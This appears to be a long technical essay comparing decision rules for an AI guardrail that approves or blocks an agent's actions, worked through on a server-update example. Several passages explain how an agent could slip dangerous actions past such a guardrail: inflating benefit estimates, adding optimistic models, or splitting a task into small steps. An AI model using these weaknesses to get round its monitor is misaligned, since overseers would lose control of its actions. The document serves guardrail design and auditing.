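*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) proposes a guardrail for generative AI that considers five conditions a request might be in, from benign to imminent severe harm, and a set of posteriors over those conditions. A response's risk is its largest expected catastrophic loss under any of these posteriors, on a scale from 0 to 1. The guardrail rejects every response whose risk is above a fixed ceiling. Among the rest, it chooses the one with the smallest penalty for wrongly refused requests, lost privacy, human review and delay. If every response is above the ceiling, it takes the permitted response with the lowest risk. When uncertainty is high, or the two safest responses have almost the same risk, it sends the case to internal review if that is authorised and refuses otherwise.

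The default set contains every posterior that is a mixture of the estimated one, with weight 1 − ε, and any other distribution at all, with weight ε. The risk then has a simple formula:

risk = (1 − ε) × average loss + ε × worst loss

With ε = 0 this is plain averaging, and as ε approaches 1 it becomes the pure worst case. Eslamimehr calls ε the shift tolerance because it allows for changes in conditions since the designers calibrated the system. A larger ε can only make the guardrail stricter.

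The same formula can be applied to the payoffs in the server-update table, with the three models in place of the five conditions. Allow then scores 68 − 168ε and the staged release scores 49 − 69ε. Allow scores highest if ε is below about 0.19, the staged release from there to 0.71, and Block above that. Raising ε therefore moves the guardrail from Allow to Block through the staged release, whereas changing the credibility cut-off skips the staged release.

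The formula also puts a minimum on the risk. If a normal answer would have a loss of 1 in the worst condition, its risk is at least ε, however harmless the request looks. With ε at 5% and a ceiling of 4%, the guardrail could never answer normally. A designer therefore has to choose ε and the ceiling together.

*SAGE* is a design with proofs about its rules, but nobody has yet shown how it performs in deployment. Its experiment compared the responses of ten commercial models to 84 test prompts each, and the software controlled no live traffic. The formula is still useful because someone auditing a decision can check the calculation by hand.

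#### Blocking everything, and never learning

A more serious objection is that maxmin can lead a guardrail to refuse everything, which would stop all useful work. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* warns more generally that focusing only on bad outcomes can produce extreme policies that do poorly in normal conditions.

The best reply is to offer the guardrail safer actions. Both ways of installing the update risk the same loss of 1,000. Installing it on a single expendable server might gain only 10, but if harm there means a loss of 100 and has a probability of 8% under M3, the expected payoff under M3 is 10 − 8 = 2. That is better than blocking, so maxmin chooses it. Maxmin generally favours actions that cap the possible loss, such as running small trials, making reversible changes and working on copies. Where no such action exists, as with sending a confidential file to an outsider,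 the designer has to narrow the set of models or accept the refusals.

The objection about learning is serious because maxmin may select blocking an update over testing it first. Consider a plan to run the update 20 times on an isolated copy of a server and to install it everywhere only if nothing goes wrong. Under M3, each test has a 20% chance of revealing harm, so the probability that all 20 reveal none is 1.2%. The plan's expected payoffs are 100 under M1, about 27 under M2 and about −1 under M3. Blocking has a worst case of 0, so maxmin selects it even if the tests are free. The same is true for any other test of this kind, because blocking is the best action under M3 and any plan that might end in an installation therefore has a negative payoff under that model.

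So a guardrail like this won't get the evidence it lacks if it decides whether to test. The remedy is to let someone else decide. If company policy is to run the 20 tests regardless, and all come out clean, M3's posterior weight falls from 10% to about 0.16%. M3 then drops out of the credible set for any κ above that, and maxmin allows the update. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a human mentor demonstrate safe behaviour, which has a similar effect.

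### Harm outside the credible set

Maxmin can also be too lenient, because nothing outside the set affects its choice. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) calls it "a natural instinct" to choose the action with the best worst case within a set of likely outcomes, and examines what guarantee about the set would justify this. Earlier work by Kiyani and colleagues gives one answer, that the rule is optimal for someone who cares only about a fixed share of cases, such as 95%, however bad the other 5% are.

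A guardrail against disasters has to care about the other 5%. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, consider a decision-maker who knows only that the outcome lies in the set with probability at least 1 − δ, and who wants to minimise expected loss in the worst case. If the worst loss outside the set is larger than the worst loss inside, the quantity to minimise is:

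worst loss inside + δ × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

If the worst loss outside isn't larger, only the first term remains. The two terms arise because an adversary who chose the probabilities would put 1 − δ on the worst outcome inside the set and the remaining δ on the worst outcome outside. Plain maxmin leaves out the second term, so it gives no reason to hedge against a disaster that the set excludes.

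The same arithmetic works when the set contains models instead of outcomes. Suppose the credible set is M1 and M2, the chance that the truth lies outside it is δ, and the worst possibility outside is M3. Allowing the update then scores 60 − 160δ, and the staged release scores 50 − 70δ. At δ = 10% the two are almost level, at 44 and 43, and the staged release wins above about 11%. Plain maxmin without M3 would allow the update, 60 to 50, whatever the value of δ. The penalty therefore removes much of the jump caused by dropping M3.

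It also requires the designer to put a limit on how bad the loss could be outside the set. If the worst case there is certain harm, the payoffs outside are −900 for Allow and −940 for the staged release. With δ at 10%, the scores become −36 and −49, and the guardrail should block. For open-ended harms, the limit may be little better than a guess.

Another difficulty is that the formula needs the probability of 1 − δ to hold for the particular case at hand, while methods can usually guarantee it only on average over cases. Wang and Dobriban use their rule with the weaker guarantee anyway. In their tests, which included medical diagnosis, it led to fewer critical mistakes than choosing by the worst case inside the set, especially where errors outside the set led to large losses. The guarantee for the credible set in the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues has a similar gap. It limits how often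 the true model drops out of the set across all the data that the guardrail might see, but after some unlucky data the chance that the true model has dropped out can be much higher.

### Alpha-maxmin: giving some weight to the best case

Alpha-maxmin softens the rule by ranking actions by

α × worst-case expected payoff + (1 − α) × best-case expected payoff

where α, the pessimism weight, is between 0 and 1. With α = 1 this is maxmin, and with α = 0 it is "maxmax", which trusts the best case entirely.

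In the server-update table, Allow scores 100 − 200α, the staged release scores 60 − 80α and Block scores 0.

| Action | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 60 | 0 | −60 |
| Staged release | 44 | 20 | −4 |
| Block | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Allow wins if α is below 1/3, the staged release wins between 1/3 and 3/4, and Block wins above 3/4.

In this table, M1 is the best model and M3 the worst for both kinds of installation, so the score is the average payoff with a weight of α on M3, 1 − α on M1 and zero on M2. A designer who chooses α = 0.6 therefore decides as if M3 were 60% likely, although its posterior weight is 10%.

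#### Hurwicz's rule

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed weighting an action's best and worst outcomes this way in 1951, for decisions where the evidence is too thin to give any probabilities. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, a blog post on the history of the rule, he was less interested in the exact formula than in the general class of rules that consider only the best and worst cases. He found that any rule meeting a few mild-looking conditions must belong to this class. The most important conditions are that the choice doesn't depend on which state has which payoff, or on whether a state is described as one possibility or split into two with the same payoffs.

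The second condition is attractive for a guardrail because the number of models on a list depends partly on how people happened to write them down. But the conditions make the rule indifferent between an action worth 100, 60 and −100 under the three models and another worth 100, 100 and −100, although the second is better under M2 and no worse under the others. As the post points out, requiring the second action to be strictly better would make the conditions inconsistent. Maxmin is also indifferent between the two actions. A guardrail can sensibly break such ties by comparing averages.

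In *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002; journal version 2004) gave a theoretical basis for using alpha-maxmin with sets of probability models. They wanted to separate how much ambiguity a person perceives from how the person reacts to it. They call one action unambiguously better than another if the person still prefers it when both are mixed with any third action. This means that the first action has at least as high an expected payoff under every model in a set that represents the perceived ambiguity. In the server-update table, no action is unambiguously better than another, so the choice depends on the attitude to ambiguity. Alpha-maxmin is the special case in which a single number α describes that attitude for every action. In this framework, maxmin is the most ambiguity-averse attitude possible for a given set.

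The rule is still used to plan for disasters. In *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply it to protecting buildings from earthquakes when planners know each building's chance of collapse but not how likely the buildings are to collapse together. If a planner has three buildings and enough resources to make two safe, fully protecting two means that exactly one will collapse. Spreading the protection evenly gives each building a one-in-three chance of collapse, but all three might collapse at once. A guardrail faces a similar problem when it knows roughly how often one server fails after an update, but not whether the servers share a fault. Alpha-maxmin suits these cases well because there is a natural set of models but no obvious prior over them.

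### Why α and the size of the set are hard to tell apart

Different combinations of the set of models and α can produce exactly the same decisions, so we can't conclude from the decisions alone that the set represents the guardrail's information and α represents its level of caution.

Suppose an action's only uncertain result is whether harm occurs, and estimates of that probability range from 0% to 20%. With α = 0.75, alpha-maxmin uses an effective estimate of 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 0% = 15%. Maxmin with a narrower range, from 5% to 15%, also uses 15%. The two rules match for any action that depends only on this event, including one that pays off when harm occurs, such as insurance. Ravanelli and Svindland (2017), in *Ambiguity sensitive preferences in Ellsberg Frameworks*, prove that this always happens when only two states have ambiguous probabilities. The rule is maxmin with a smaller set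 when α is above 1/2, plain averaging when α is exactly 1/2, and maxmax when α is below 1/2. So for a guardrail with a single yes-or-no harm, the designer can achieve the same effect as α by changing the range.

With more states, alpha-maxmin can differ from maxmin, but the problem remains. Hartmann (2021), in *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gives an example with three states in which the set contains every distribution within a given radius of a central one. A radius of 1/4 with α = 5/8 produces the same preferences as a radius of 1/8 with α = 3/4, or a radius of 1/16 with α = 1, because α and the radius affect choices only through the product (2α − 1) × radius. An auditor who sees only a guardrail's decisions can't tell whether it combines mild caution with a large set of models or extreme caution with a small one.

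Two guardrails that use different combinations of α and a set of models can agree on every decision until new evidence arrives, then disagree. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020), in *Objective Rationality Foundations for (Dynamic) α-MEU*, describe two such combinations that rank every action identically at first. A bet that pays 1 in the first of three states is worth 1/3 under both. After evidence rules out the third state and each guardrail updates its models by Bayes' rule, the bet is worth about 0.44 under one combination and 0.50 under the other.

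#### Trouble with the 2004 axioms

The same problem undermines part of the theory. The axioms of Ghirardato and colleagues require the set in the formula to match the set that the unambiguous preferences reveal. In *The α-MEU model*, Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2009) show that with a finite number of states, alpha-maxmin satisfies these axioms only if α is 0 or 1. The harm estimates above give a rough idea of why. The formula uses a range of 0% to 20%, but the choices it produces reveal a range of 5% to 15%. The axioms can hold when there is a continuum of states, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1.

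A guardrail that tracks a finite list of possible harms falls in the finite case, so those axioms can't justify an intermediate α for it. The formula is still usable, and later work has partly filled the gap. Hartmann gives axioms for every value of α except 1/2, though these axioms are hard to judge by intuition and concern pairs of actions that hedge each other perfectly. Frick and colleagues use two rankings instead of one. The first contains only the comparisons the person finds uncontroversial, meaning those on which every model agrees, and the second is the complete ranking the person gives when forced to choose. Together they determine both α and the set of models.

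This second approach is practical for a guardrail. The designer should first fix the set of models based on the evidence, record which models are in it and why, and only then choose α. If both are adjustable, a team that finds the guardrail inconvenient can loosen it by changing either one, and nobody will be able to say what changed.

### What weight on the best case means for a safety device

In experiments, people sometimes seek ambiguity and sometimes avoid it, which is one reason economists like a rule that allows for both. But a guardrail doesn't need to imitate people, and giving weight to the best case has consequences a designer might not expect.

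Adding a credible model can make an alpha-maxmin guardrail more permissive. This can't happen with maxmin if blocking has a fixed payoff, because a new model can then turn an approval into a refusal but never the reverse. With α = 0.8, alpha-maxmin blocks the server update. But if someone adds a credible model under which the full installation is worth 500, Allow scores 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 500 = 20 and the guardrail approves the update, though it is as dangerous under M3 as before. The new model's posterior weight doesn't matter as long as the model is credible, whereas an average would give a barely credible model very little influence. An agent that can shape the guardrail's estimates of benefit can therefore get dangerous actions approved.

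An α of 0.6 may sound mildly cautious but still amount to gambling. Ravanelli and Svindland study investors who know nothing about the relative odds of several ambiguous states. With three such states, investors whose α is below 2/3 prefer to bet on one state even when spreading their money evenly costs the same. With l states, the threshold is (l − 1)/l.

Suppose only one of three data centres will survive, but nobody has any idea which. Putting a backup worth 90 at one site scores 90 × (1 − α), while splitting it three ways guarantees 30. The single site scores higher if α is below 2/3. With ten sites, that threshold rises to 0.9. So no single value of α represents the same degree of caution across different problems, and a value that works well for simple approvals can work badly when the guardrail has to choose where to place a risk.

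With a simple harm threshold C, the guardrail allows an action if α × highest estimate + (1 − α) × lowest estimate is at most C. The lowest estimate can't be negative, so the highest is at most C/α. If the true model is in the set, the true probability of harm is therefore at most C/α, compared with C when α = 1. With C = 5%, the bound rises to 6.25% for α = 0.8 and to 10% for α = 0.5. A designer can choose α by deciding how large a bound is acceptable, and should then check that α on a few reference cases, as with the switches at 1/3 and 3/4 in the server-update table.

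The same calculation shows that lowering α is a poor way to reduce overcaution. In the earlier example with five models, a κ of 0.05 gave a credible set with harm estimates from 0.001 to 0.3. For the guardrail to allow that action under a 5% threshold, α could be at most about 0.16. The bound on the true probability of harm would then be about 30%, or six times the threshold. Gathering enough evidence to rule out the model with the 0.3 estimate would reduce overcaution with much less risk.

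## Smooth ambiguity: weighting models while penalising disagreement

Maxmin and alpha-maxmin use the posterior weights only to decide which models are credible. Smooth ambiguity, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) proposed in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keeps using them. It averages over the models, but first passes each model's expected payoff through a curve, φ:

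score of an action = sum over models of (weight × φ(expected payoff under that model))

The expected payoff inside the brackets accounts for risk under each model, while the curve φ accounts for ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the rule is plain averaging. If φ is concave, flattening as payoffs rise, a bad result under one model lowers the score more than an equally good result under an equally weighted model raises it. An action with the same expected payoff under every model incurs no penalty for ambiguity, however risky it is.

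An early version of the paper, *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity* (2002), gives the example of a manager whose experts disagree about a venture's chance of success. The manager may give one expert a 20% chance of being the best informed, but trust that figure less than the 20% odds of a fair lottery, and so act more cautiously. A guardrail with a posterior is in the same position. The posterior already provides the weights, so the designer only has to choose φ.

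### The server update again

The usual choice is φ(x) = −exp(−θx), where θ is the ambiguity-aversion parameter. Klibanoff and colleagues show that this is the only curved φ for which adding the same amount to every payoff never changes a ranking. That suits a guardrail, because the ranking then doesn't depend on where the designer sets zero. A loss that occurs under only one model can still change the decision, as it can with maxmin, so measuring payoffs relative to a fallback is still sensible.

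Scores on this curve are hard to read, so it helps to convert them into certainty equivalents. An action's certainty equivalent is the sure payoff that would have the same score:

certainty equivalent = −(1/θ) × ln(sum of weight × exp(−θ × expected payoff))

In the server-update table, allowing the update has expected payoffs of 100, 60 and −100 under models with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With θ = 0.01, the sum is

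0.6 × e^(−1) + 0.3 × e^(−0.6) + 0.1 × e^(1) = 0.221 + 0.165 + 0.272 = 0.657

and the certainty equivalent is −100 × ln(0.657), or about 42. For the staged release, with payoffs of 60, 50 and −20, the sum is 0.633 and the certainty equivalent is about 46. The guardrail therefore chooses the staged release, although its plain average is 19 lower.

| θ | Allow | Staged release | Block | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
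| Near 0 (plain average) | 68 | 49 | 0 | Allow |
| 0.005 | 57 | 47 | 0 | Allow |
| 0.01 | 42 | 46 | 0 | Staged release |
| 0.05 | −54 | 22 | 0 | Staged release |
| 0.2 | −88 | −8 | 0 | Block |
| Without limit (maxmin) | −100 | −20 | 0 | Block |

The rule chooses Allow if θ is below about 0.009, the staged release from there to about 0.115, and Block above that. When θ is small, the certainty equivalent is roughly the average of the models' expected payoffs minus θ/2 times their variance, so the rule penalises disagreement between models.

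This also separates the two committees that averaging scores equally. Deleting the database records has an expected payoff of 0.24 whether all ten members put the probability of harm at 6.9% or nine say 1% and one says 60%. The unanimous committee's certainty equivalent stays at 0.24 for every θ, but the divided committee's falls below zero once θ passes about 0.106, and the guardrail then blocks the deletion.

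Another advantage is that near-duplicate models do not distort the result. Splitting M3 into two identical models with 5% each leaves the sum unchanged, whereas under maxmin with a credibility cut-off, the same split could remove M3 from the decision. However, a certainty equivalent does not guarantee a minimum payoff. The staged release has a certainty equivalent of 46 at θ = 0.01, but its expected payoff is still −20 if M3 is true.

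### An adversary who changes the weights

There is another way to read the exponential formula, which *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* derives. Imagine an adversary who can shift weight between the models to make an action look bad, but pays a penalty for moving away from the posterior. The penalty is 1/θ times the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

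relative entropy = sum of new weight × ln(new weight / old weight)

The lowest total the adversary can reach, including the penalty, equals the certainty equivalent. The adversary reaches it by multiplying each model's weight by exp(−θ × expected payoff) and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

For Allow at θ = 0.01, this raises M3's weight from 10% to 41%. The expected payoff under the new weights is 7.3 and the penalty is 34.7, which together give the 42 calculated above. For the staged release, M3's weight rises only to 19%, because less is at stake. These figures are worth recording for an auditor, since someone who finds 41% much too high for M3 has a concrete reason to lower θ.

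### Distrusting the models as well as the weights

The adversary above can change the weights on the models but not the probabilities within each model. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a form of robustness for the case where the models themselves may be wrong. It lets the adversary distort the probabilities within a model, again with a relative entropy penalty. For a single model, this gives the same exponential formula, applied to individual outcomes instead of to the models' expected payoffs. Apart from the sign, this is what finance calls an entropic risk measure.

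A guardrail can penalise both risk within each model and disagreement between models, with a separate penalty for each. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, proves that the two layers collapse into one exactly when the penalties are equal. The guardrail can then apply the exponential formula once, to outcomes, using the posterior predictive, so it no longer has to keep the models separate when it decides.

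But the same θ makes the rule far stricter when it is applied to outcomes. The posterior predictive probability of harm is 3.2% for Allow and 1.1% for the staged release, and harm counts as a loss of 1,000. At θ = 0.01, the certainty equivalents are about −556 for Allow and −489 for the staged release, so the guardrail blocks. It chooses Allow only if θ is below about 0.0013, and Block if θ is above about 0.0029.

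This is because most of the uncertainty lies within the models. Disagreement between them accounts for only 11% of the variance in Allow's payoff and 5% of the variance in the staged release's. Hashidate shows that when the penalties differ, overall caution about an action is closely approximated by an average of the two penalties, weighted by these shares. In that case, no single θ applied to the posterior predictive can reproduce the guardrail's choices. A designer who worries mainly about the weights should therefore keep the layers separate, even though the merged formula is easier to compute.

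The designer also cannot freely replace the expected payoff inside φ with another risk measure. A popular choice for guarding against disasters is expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. But *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* proves that expected loss is the only measure that fits this kind of two-layer average if the rule must also reduce to the chosen measure when ambiguity plays no part.

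### How much a rare, very bad model matters

If a model has weight w and gives an action an expected payoff of −L, the action's certainty equivalent can't be higher than

−L + ln(1/w) / θ

As θ grows, the second term shrinks to zero. In the limit, smooth ambiguity becomes maxmin over every model with positive weight, however small. There is no credibility cut-off to exclude far-fetched models.

Even a moderate θ gives such models great influence, because this ceiling falls by one point for every extra point of loss, while the model's weight affects it only through a logarithm. At θ = 0.01, making a model ten times less probable raises the ceiling by only 230 points. Suppose we add a fourth model to the server example, under which the update is certain to cause harm, so that Allow is worth −900 and the staged release −940. Averaging would block the update only if this model's weight were at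 least 7%. Smooth ambiguity with θ = 0.01 would block it once the weight reached about 0.004%, or one in 24,000.

This may be what the designer wants if the model describes a real route to disaster. But few posteriors are accurate to one part in 24,000, and a guardrail that samples its models could easily miss this one. Applying a credibility cut-off first would remove the need to find it, but would bring back the jumps that smooth ambiguity avoids. A better check is to list the worst models separately, estimate their weights as carefully as possible, and report how much the decision depends on them.

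### Setting θ

One way to set θ is to ask the people responsible which bets they would accept. Suppose two models are equally probable, and an action has an expected payoff of 100 under one and −L under the other. Someone who would accept the action only up to L = 50 has a θ of about 0.0096, which leads to the staged release. If they would accept losses up to L = 55, θ is about 0.008, and the guardrail allows the update. Few people know their limits that precisely, so it is best to treat the answer as a range and check whether the decision changes within it.

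Another way to set θ is to ask about a trade between benefit and catastrophe. Suppose an action is worth 100 unless an unlikely model is true, in which case its expected payoff is −900. If 1% is the highest weight on that model at which the company would still accept the action, θ is about 0.0039. The person who stopped at L = 50 would have to refuse unless the weight were below about one in 9,300. It is useful to ask both questions, because if they give widely different values of θ, no exponential φ with a single θ describes what the company wants.

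The value of θ also depends on the units. If payoffs are measured in hundreds instead of single units, θ must be multiplied by 100 to keep the same choices. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) notes that the ambiguity parameter and the scale of payoffs affect choices only through their product, so one can't infer θ from choices without first fixing the scale.

One study analysed an experiment in which 154 people divided money between three outcomes, one with a known probability of one third and two with unknown probabilities. It fitted alpha-maxmin instead of smooth ambiguity because of the scale problem. On average, people were only mildly averse to ambiguity, but they varied widely. A guardrail based on the average person's bets might therefore allow too much catastrophic risk, and bets over small sums are weak evidence about how to treat a disaster.

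A θ that works for large decisions can also fail for small ones. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, show that the effect of ambiguity aversion disappears as the time between decisions shrinks if θ stays fixed. Suppose an agent splits the update into 100 steps, each with a hundredth of the payoffs, and the guardrail judges each step separately with θ = 0.01 and the original weights. Allow's certainty equivalents then add up to about 68, almost the plain average, and the guardrail allows every step. To stay as cautious as before, it would have to multiply θ by 100. An agent that can choose the size of its requests could exploit this, so θ should depend on the size of the whole task.

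### When the weights are in dispute

Smooth ambiguity helps least when the main doubt is about the weights. At θ = 0.01, the guardrail ranks the staged release above Allow if M3's weight is above about 8.5%, compared with 27% under plain averaging. Even with this lower threshold, an error of two percentage points in the weight can still reverse the decision. No choice of θ can determine how much weight to give each of the two theories about recorded harm.

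Epstein (2010) turned a similar worry into a thought experiment in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*. An urn contains one red ball and two others that are blue or green. A draw from a second urn decides whether those two are one blue and one green, both blue or both green. The second urn also has three balls, one labelled "red" and two labelled "blue" or "green" in an unknown mix.

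Someone who dislikes ambiguity should prefer to bet on red in both urns. But the original theory assumes that people treat bets on which model is right as ordinary expected-payoff bets, without aversion to ambiguity. If the models are the first urn's three possible compositions, the theory therefore allows caution about the first urn but not the second. Epstein thinks this is backwards, because people know even less about the second urn.

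Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012) reply in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that Epstein chose the wrong models. If each possible composition of the *second* urn is a model, a concave φ produces caution about both urns, and more about the second. This answers the paradox, but it also makes the guardrail's decision depend on what the designer counts as a model.

Suppose two equally trusted analysts agree on the three models of the server update, but one gives M3 a weight of 10% and the other 30%. If the guardrail pools their weights and keeps M1, M2 and M3 as the models, then at θ = 0.01 the staged release beats Allow by 36 to 12. If it treats each analyst's weighting as a model, as the reply suggests, it averages over M1, M2 and M3 before applying φ. Allow then wins by 48 to 41, because φ penalises only the disagreement between the analysts.

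The right arrangement depends on what M3 represents. If M3 describes a known manufacturing fault that affects 10% of updates, its weight is a reliable frequency, and the guardrail should treat the fault as risk and average over it. If M3 is a rival theory of how the software works, φ should apply to it directly. The designer should decide which case applies before seeing the answer each arrangement gives.

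#### Can one setting teach us θ for another?

Epstein also objects to measuring θ in one setting and using it in another. Suppose people learn that the second urn contains some balls of each label. They should become less wary of betting on blue in the first urn, but their weights on its three possible compositions stay the same. So φ has to change, although it was supposed to describe the person, not the urn. In the reply, the new information rules out the most lopsided compositions of the second urn, so the weights change and φ can stay fixed.

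The reply seems right that φ can carry over if the models capture everything people know. But a guardrail's models rarely capture that much, and the step-size problem arises even when they do. Choosing θ using cases that resemble the guardrail's decisions is safer than borrowing it from urn experiments.

Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later derived the rule from choices between ordinary actions instead of bets on which model is right. But they study a case where the decision-maker believes data can reveal the true model, and that condition doesn't hold for the two theories about recorded harm.

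#### Spreading work across independent unknowns

Epstein's other thought experiment has two urns, each with 50 red and blue balls in unknown proportions. People on opposite sides of the planet chose the proportions independently. Epstein argues that someone averse to ambiguity needn't prefer splitting a bet between the urns to placing it all on one. Klibanoff and colleagues disagree, because splitting halves the exposure to each unknown. They cite an experiment in which ambiguity-averse people tended to prefer the split.

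Suppose a guardrail must choose whether an agent uses one of two unfamiliar tools or divides the work between them. Each tool is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0, independently of the other. Maxmin scores both one tool and the split at 0, and alpha-maxmin also scores them equally. Averaging gives both 50. Smooth ambiguity with θ = 0.01 gives 38 for one tool and 44 for the split. Preferring the split seems sensible, because it makes a value of 0 less likely without lowering the average value.

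### When the rule is almost plain averaging

Some forms of smooth ambiguity hardly differ from averaging. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, study the curve φ(x) = x − e^(−x) for payoffs of zero or more. It bends noticeably near zero but is almost straight for large payoffs. They show that the resulting score never differs from the plain average by more than 1, whatever the models and weights. That difference is negligible if payoffs run into the hundreds, so a guardrail could use the plain average instead.

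The result does not cover −exp(−θx), where the gap between the average and the certainty equivalent can grow without limit as the stakes rise. At θ = 0.01, Allow's certainty equivalent is 26 below its average. If every payoff in the table were ten times larger, the average would be 680 and the certainty equivalent about −770, a gap of about 1,450.

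## Minimax regret: limiting the shortfall from the best available action

Minimax regret doesn't use weights on the models or require a hard-to-set parameter like those in alpha-maxmin and smooth ambiguity. Savage suggested it in 1951, in a review of Wald's book, because he thought considering only the worst case was too pessimistic.

An action's regret under a model is its shortfall from the best action available:

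regret = highest expected payoff of any available action under that model − expected payoff of this action under that model

Minimax regret finds each action's largest regret across the credible models, then chooses the action for which this number is smallest. In the server-update table, the best action is Allow under M1 (worth 100) and M2 (worth 60), and Block under M3 (worth 0). The regrets are:

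| Action | M1 | M2 | M3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Staged release | 40 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Block | 100 | 60 | 0 | 100 |

The staged release has the lowest maximum regret by a wide margin. Whichever of the three models is true, it is at most 40 worse than the action the guardrail would have chosen if it had known. In their paper on superintelligence, Dominitz and Manski describe minimax regret as appealing because maximum regret measures how far an action can be from optimal. They don't claim that using it is more intelligent than using maxmin or averaging.

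Minimax regret also ignores losses that the guardrail can't affect. An unavoidable loss of 500 under M1 made maxmin allow the update, but it lowers every payoff under M1 by 500, including the best one, so the regrets stay the same. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, see this as a major advantage for planners. A plan for building power stations shouldn't depend on how much a separate hydrogen network would cost, but it can if the planner minimises the worst total cost.

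They also compare the rules on a toy problem with three options and two equally likely scenarios, where every loss is a random number between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst loss gives an average loss of 0.343, minimax regret gives 0.329, and averaging with the correct weights gives 0.325. Minimax regret therefore does only 0.004 worse here than the rule that uses the correct weights. Equal odds favour a rule that ignores them, though, and the gap could be much larger when one model is far less likely than the others.

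Minimax regret depends on the choice of models as much as maxmin does. No action in the table has its largest regret under M2, so removing M2 would not change the choice, but removing M3 would switch it to Allow. Anderson and Zachary warn that a planner who uses such a rule to avoid arbitrary probabilities may instead rely on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

### Two benchmarks for regret

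The regrets above compare the guardrail with someone who knows which model is true. Another version compares it with someone who also knows how chance events will turn out, such as whether this particular update will cause harm. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) uses this version. It calculates the regret in each possible state of the world, averages these regrets using one model's probabilities, and repeats this for every model to find the largest average.

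Research on choosing medical treatments and public policies often uses the model-by-model version instead. For example, *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) measures a policy's shortfall from the best policy under each distribution that the data allow.

The choice of benchmark can change the decision. Suppose any fault that would cause harm in a staged release would also cause harm in a full installation. Under M3, there is then an 80% chance that neither causes harm, a 12% chance that only the full installation does, and an 8% chance that both do. Someone with perfect foresight would install the update everywhere in the first case (worth 100), stage it in the second (worth 60) and block it in the third (worth 0). These choices are worth 87.2 on average, whereas the best single action under M3 is worth 0. When regret is measured against perfect foresight, the largest regrets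 are about 187 for Allow, 107 for the staged release and 100 for Block, so the guardrail blocks the update.

With only one model, both versions would choose the same action as averaging, because the benchmark doesn't depend on the action. Lim and Park (2026) explain in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that regret-based and payoff-based rules diverge when there are several sets of weights, because the benchmark then varies from one set to another. In the server example, perfect foresight raises the benchmark by 0 under M1, 38 under M2 and 87 under M3. The state-by-state version therefore gives extra influence to models in which a lot depends on luck.

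For a guardrail, it makes more sense to calculate regret model by model, because the guardrail has to decide which model to trust and can't predict whether an event with a 20% chance will happen. Regrets below are calculated model by model unless stated otherwise.

### Why there is no ceiling on harm

Minimax regret counts the benefit lost by needless blocking the same way it counts a loss from harm. In the table, Block has a regret of 100 because the update is harmless under M1. Counting lost benefit makes the rule much less prone than maxmin to refusing everything, but it also means the rule doesn't limit how dangerous an approved action can be.

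When a guardrail can only allow or block an action, and credible estimates of the probability of harm fall on both sides of the break-even point, minimax regret allows the action if the midpoint of the highest and lowest estimates is below break-even. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) describes the same result for a doctor choosing between monitoring a patient and treating them aggressively. The server update breaks even at 10%, so if the estimates ranged from 0% to 19%, the guardrail would allow it because the midpoint is 9.5%. Alpha-maxmin with α = 1/2 would behave the same way.

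An optimistic model can also get a dangerous action approved. If M1 valued the full installation at 170 instead of 100, the staged release's largest regret would rise to 110. Minimax regret would then select Allow, whose largest regret would be 100, even though Allow would be just as dangerous under M3 as before.

Some economists consider it a strength that regret treats the two kinds of mistake alike. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) criticises standard hypothesis tests for capping the probability of one kind of error without considering how much loss each kind causes. When there are two options, regret is the probability of choosing the wrong one multiplied by the resulting loss, for either kind of mistake. This is a good argument if the payoffs are right, but the loss from a possible disaster is often a guess, and a designer may reasonably want protection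 that doesn't depend on it.

#### Adding a harm limit

One remedy is for the guardrail to first remove every action whose highest credible probability of harm is above a hard limit, then use minimax regret to choose among the rest. A limit of 10% removes Allow, which has a 20% chance of harm under M3, and keeps the staged release, which has 8%. The guardrail then chooses the staged release over Block because its largest regret is 20, compared with 60 for Block. If the true model is in the credible set, the true probability of harm from the chosen action is at most 10%.

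Adding the limit sacrifices some of the advantages of minimax regret. With a limit of 5%, the guardrail would block the update even if a staged release were worth 10,000 under M1, because the limit does not depend on benefits. Critics of hypothesis tests object to the same kind of one-sided cap. The limit also means that the guardrail's choice can change abruptly, as it can under maxmin, because one barely credible model can rule out an action.

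These drawbacks are easier to accept if the limit applies only to severe harms and the guardrail has several safer actions to choose from. The guardrail can then use regret to settle ordinary trade-offs between speed, cost and minor faults, where the payoff estimates are more reliable.

### How an option that is never chosen can change the decision

Regret depends on the best available action, so adding an option can change the regret of all the others. Suppose the guardrail can also replace the software with another supplier's product. This countermeasure has a payoff of −60 under M1 and M2, where the current software is mostly sound, and 85 under M3, where it has serious faults. Adding it raises the best payoff under M3 from 0 to 85.

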